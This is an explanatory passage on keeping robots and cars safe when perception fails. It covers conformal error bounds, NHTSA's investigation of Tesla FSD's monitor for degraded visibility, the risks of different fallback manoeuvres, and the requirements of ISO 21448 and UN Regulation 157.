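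$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the bound. With 999 examples and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$ of 1 per cent, this is the 990th error. A new error then stays within the bound with a probability of at least 99 per cent, however heavy the tails are.

The guarantee requires the new example and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive video frames are not exchangeable, and a bound calibrated in clear air does not hold in smoke. The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If it is foggy 2 per cent of the time, a bound that always holds in clear air but only half the time in fog still holds 99 per cent of the time overall. A finite bound with a one-in-ten-million risk of failure also needs nearly ten million calibration examples.

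### The investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. When Tesla began to drop radar, it added software to detect when poor visibility was degrading the cameras. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether that software works.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the case on 17 October 2024 with four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The problem was first described as how the system reacted to poor visibility, and by March 2026, more specifically, as a failure to detect the degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately.

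On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the agency's last investigative step before closing a case or pushing for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

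In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found further crashes when it reviewed Tesla's responses. In those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The findings so far concern individual crashes, and NHTSA has not found that the cars have the alleged safety defect.

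Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, but its stated concern covers both the original and the updated monitor.

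The nine crashes can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks Tesla for much of the evidence needed to judge a monitor. It requests the time from when the view is first obscured to when the system detects this, and the times from detection to the alert and to disengagement. It also asks for counts of missed detections and false alarms for two versions of the monitor.

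These intervals matter because a driver may need the warning before any obstacle is visible. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond travels 75 metres before braking. If fog limits visibility to 60 metres, an alert given only once an obstacle is visible comes too late.

The letter also covers false alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency asks what evidence supported the change, which updates reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates caused more missed detections. Fewer nuisance alarms can make drivers take the remaining ones more seriously, but a quieter alert is easier to overlook.

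The agency also wants all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is weak evidence about those limits.

Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA quotes this alongside broader claims, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they match the system's abilities. NHTSA tentatively suggests, based on the crash reports, that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded those abilities.

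Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, because Tesla said it needed more time to locate and compile the material. The delayed answers include those about the individual crashes, the "Radar Saves Us" document and the reduction of false braking. As of early October 2026, the case still appeared to be open, with no announced recall and no published reply to the July letter.

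Confidentiality makes Tesla's side hard to assess. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that the company claimed confidentiality for one entire response, so no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained redaction requests. The public evidence is enough to doubt the monitor's warnings in these crashes, but not to calculate how often the monitor fails.

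### When a fallback is itself unsafe

After a warning, the robot needs a fallback that does not depend on whatever has just failed.

| Fallback | What must still work | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Estimate of visibility | Faster traffic behind can't see the robot |
| Stopping | Brakes and a safe place to stop | Live traffic lane, level crossing, fire |
| Hovering | Estimates of tilt and speed | Strong wind, low battery, heat |
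| Returning | Position, open route, battery | Spoofed position, blocked route, headwind |
| Human takeover | Attentive person, and a link if remote | Short notice, jammed link |

Slowing keeps the stopping distance within the visible range, but it makes the car an obstacle to others. Suppose a car slows to 10 m/s in fog while the car behind approaches at 30 m/s. If the driver behind reacts after two seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², they must see the slow car from at least 69 metres away to avoid a collision. If the first car has stopped, they need 124 metres.

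Two fatal crashes in 2026 show the danger of a car being stopped on a highway. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that had stopped in a live lane in Florida for reasons police could not explain. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports a similar crash weeks later in Mesa. Driver assistance was engaged in both cars. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. The cars may have stopped as a fallback, for a phantom obstacle or for some other reason, so the crashes are not evidence of a fault in a fallback.

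A drone needs to measure its motion even to hover. If smoke blocks its camera and lidar, and its estimate of vertical is off by one degree, it accelerates sideways at about 0.17 m/s² and drifts about two metres in five seconds. Descending may be safer over an empty floor, but not over a crowd or a busy road.

Returning takes longer than many simple battery rules allow for. A drone with an airspeed of 12 m/s and a tailwind of 8 m/s covers 1,200 metres in one minute, then needs five minutes to fly back. The route may also have closed, as it did for the CERBERUS robot behind the barrier. If someone is spoofing the drone's GNSS, a return flight that relies on it will end in the wrong place. Some robots continue the mission alone after losing their radio link, which avoids the return flight but requires their other sensors to work.

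Human takeover fails when the person has stopped paying attention or gets too little notice. In fog, a driver may not see any farther than the car's cameras, but a timely handover lets them slow down before reaching an obstacle.

Whether to stop on an uncertain alarm depends on the risks of stopping and of continuing. Suppose stopping on a motorway causes a serious crash once in 10,000 stops, and continuing after a real perception failure causes one once in 100 failures. Stopping is then safer only if more than 1 per cent of alarms are real. If slowing gently carries a tenth of the risk of stopping and would prevent most of the same crashes, the software should slow down first and stop only if the evidence of a failure grows.

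### What safety standards require

ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even though every component works as designed, such as fog blocking a camera's view. A broken circuit falls under ISO 26262, and deliberate attacks fall mainly under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard.

ISO 21448 requires developers to specify what the function should do and where, then identify its limitations and the conditions that can trigger a hazard. They must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. If the risk is unreasonable, they must improve the function, restrict its use or change how it hands over control. They then test the known hazardous scenarios, use further testing to argue that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and keep monitoring the vehicle in use.

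ISO 21448 sets no maximum miss rate for a fog detector and no fixed time for its warning. Developers choose their own acceptance criteria and must justify them. This flexibility makes sense for functions as different as parking and motorway driving, but it means compliance alone does not show how safe a car is in fog. The standard is voluntary in the United States, and NHTSA's case against Tesla rests on federal law about safety defects.

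UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems that let the driver stop supervising under certain conditions. When such a system signals the driver to take over, it normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop. At 30 m/s, the car travels 300 metres in that time, so the system has to detect worsening visibility well before it loses the ability to drive. The rule does not apply to FSD as sold in the United States, because its driver is supposed to be supervising already.
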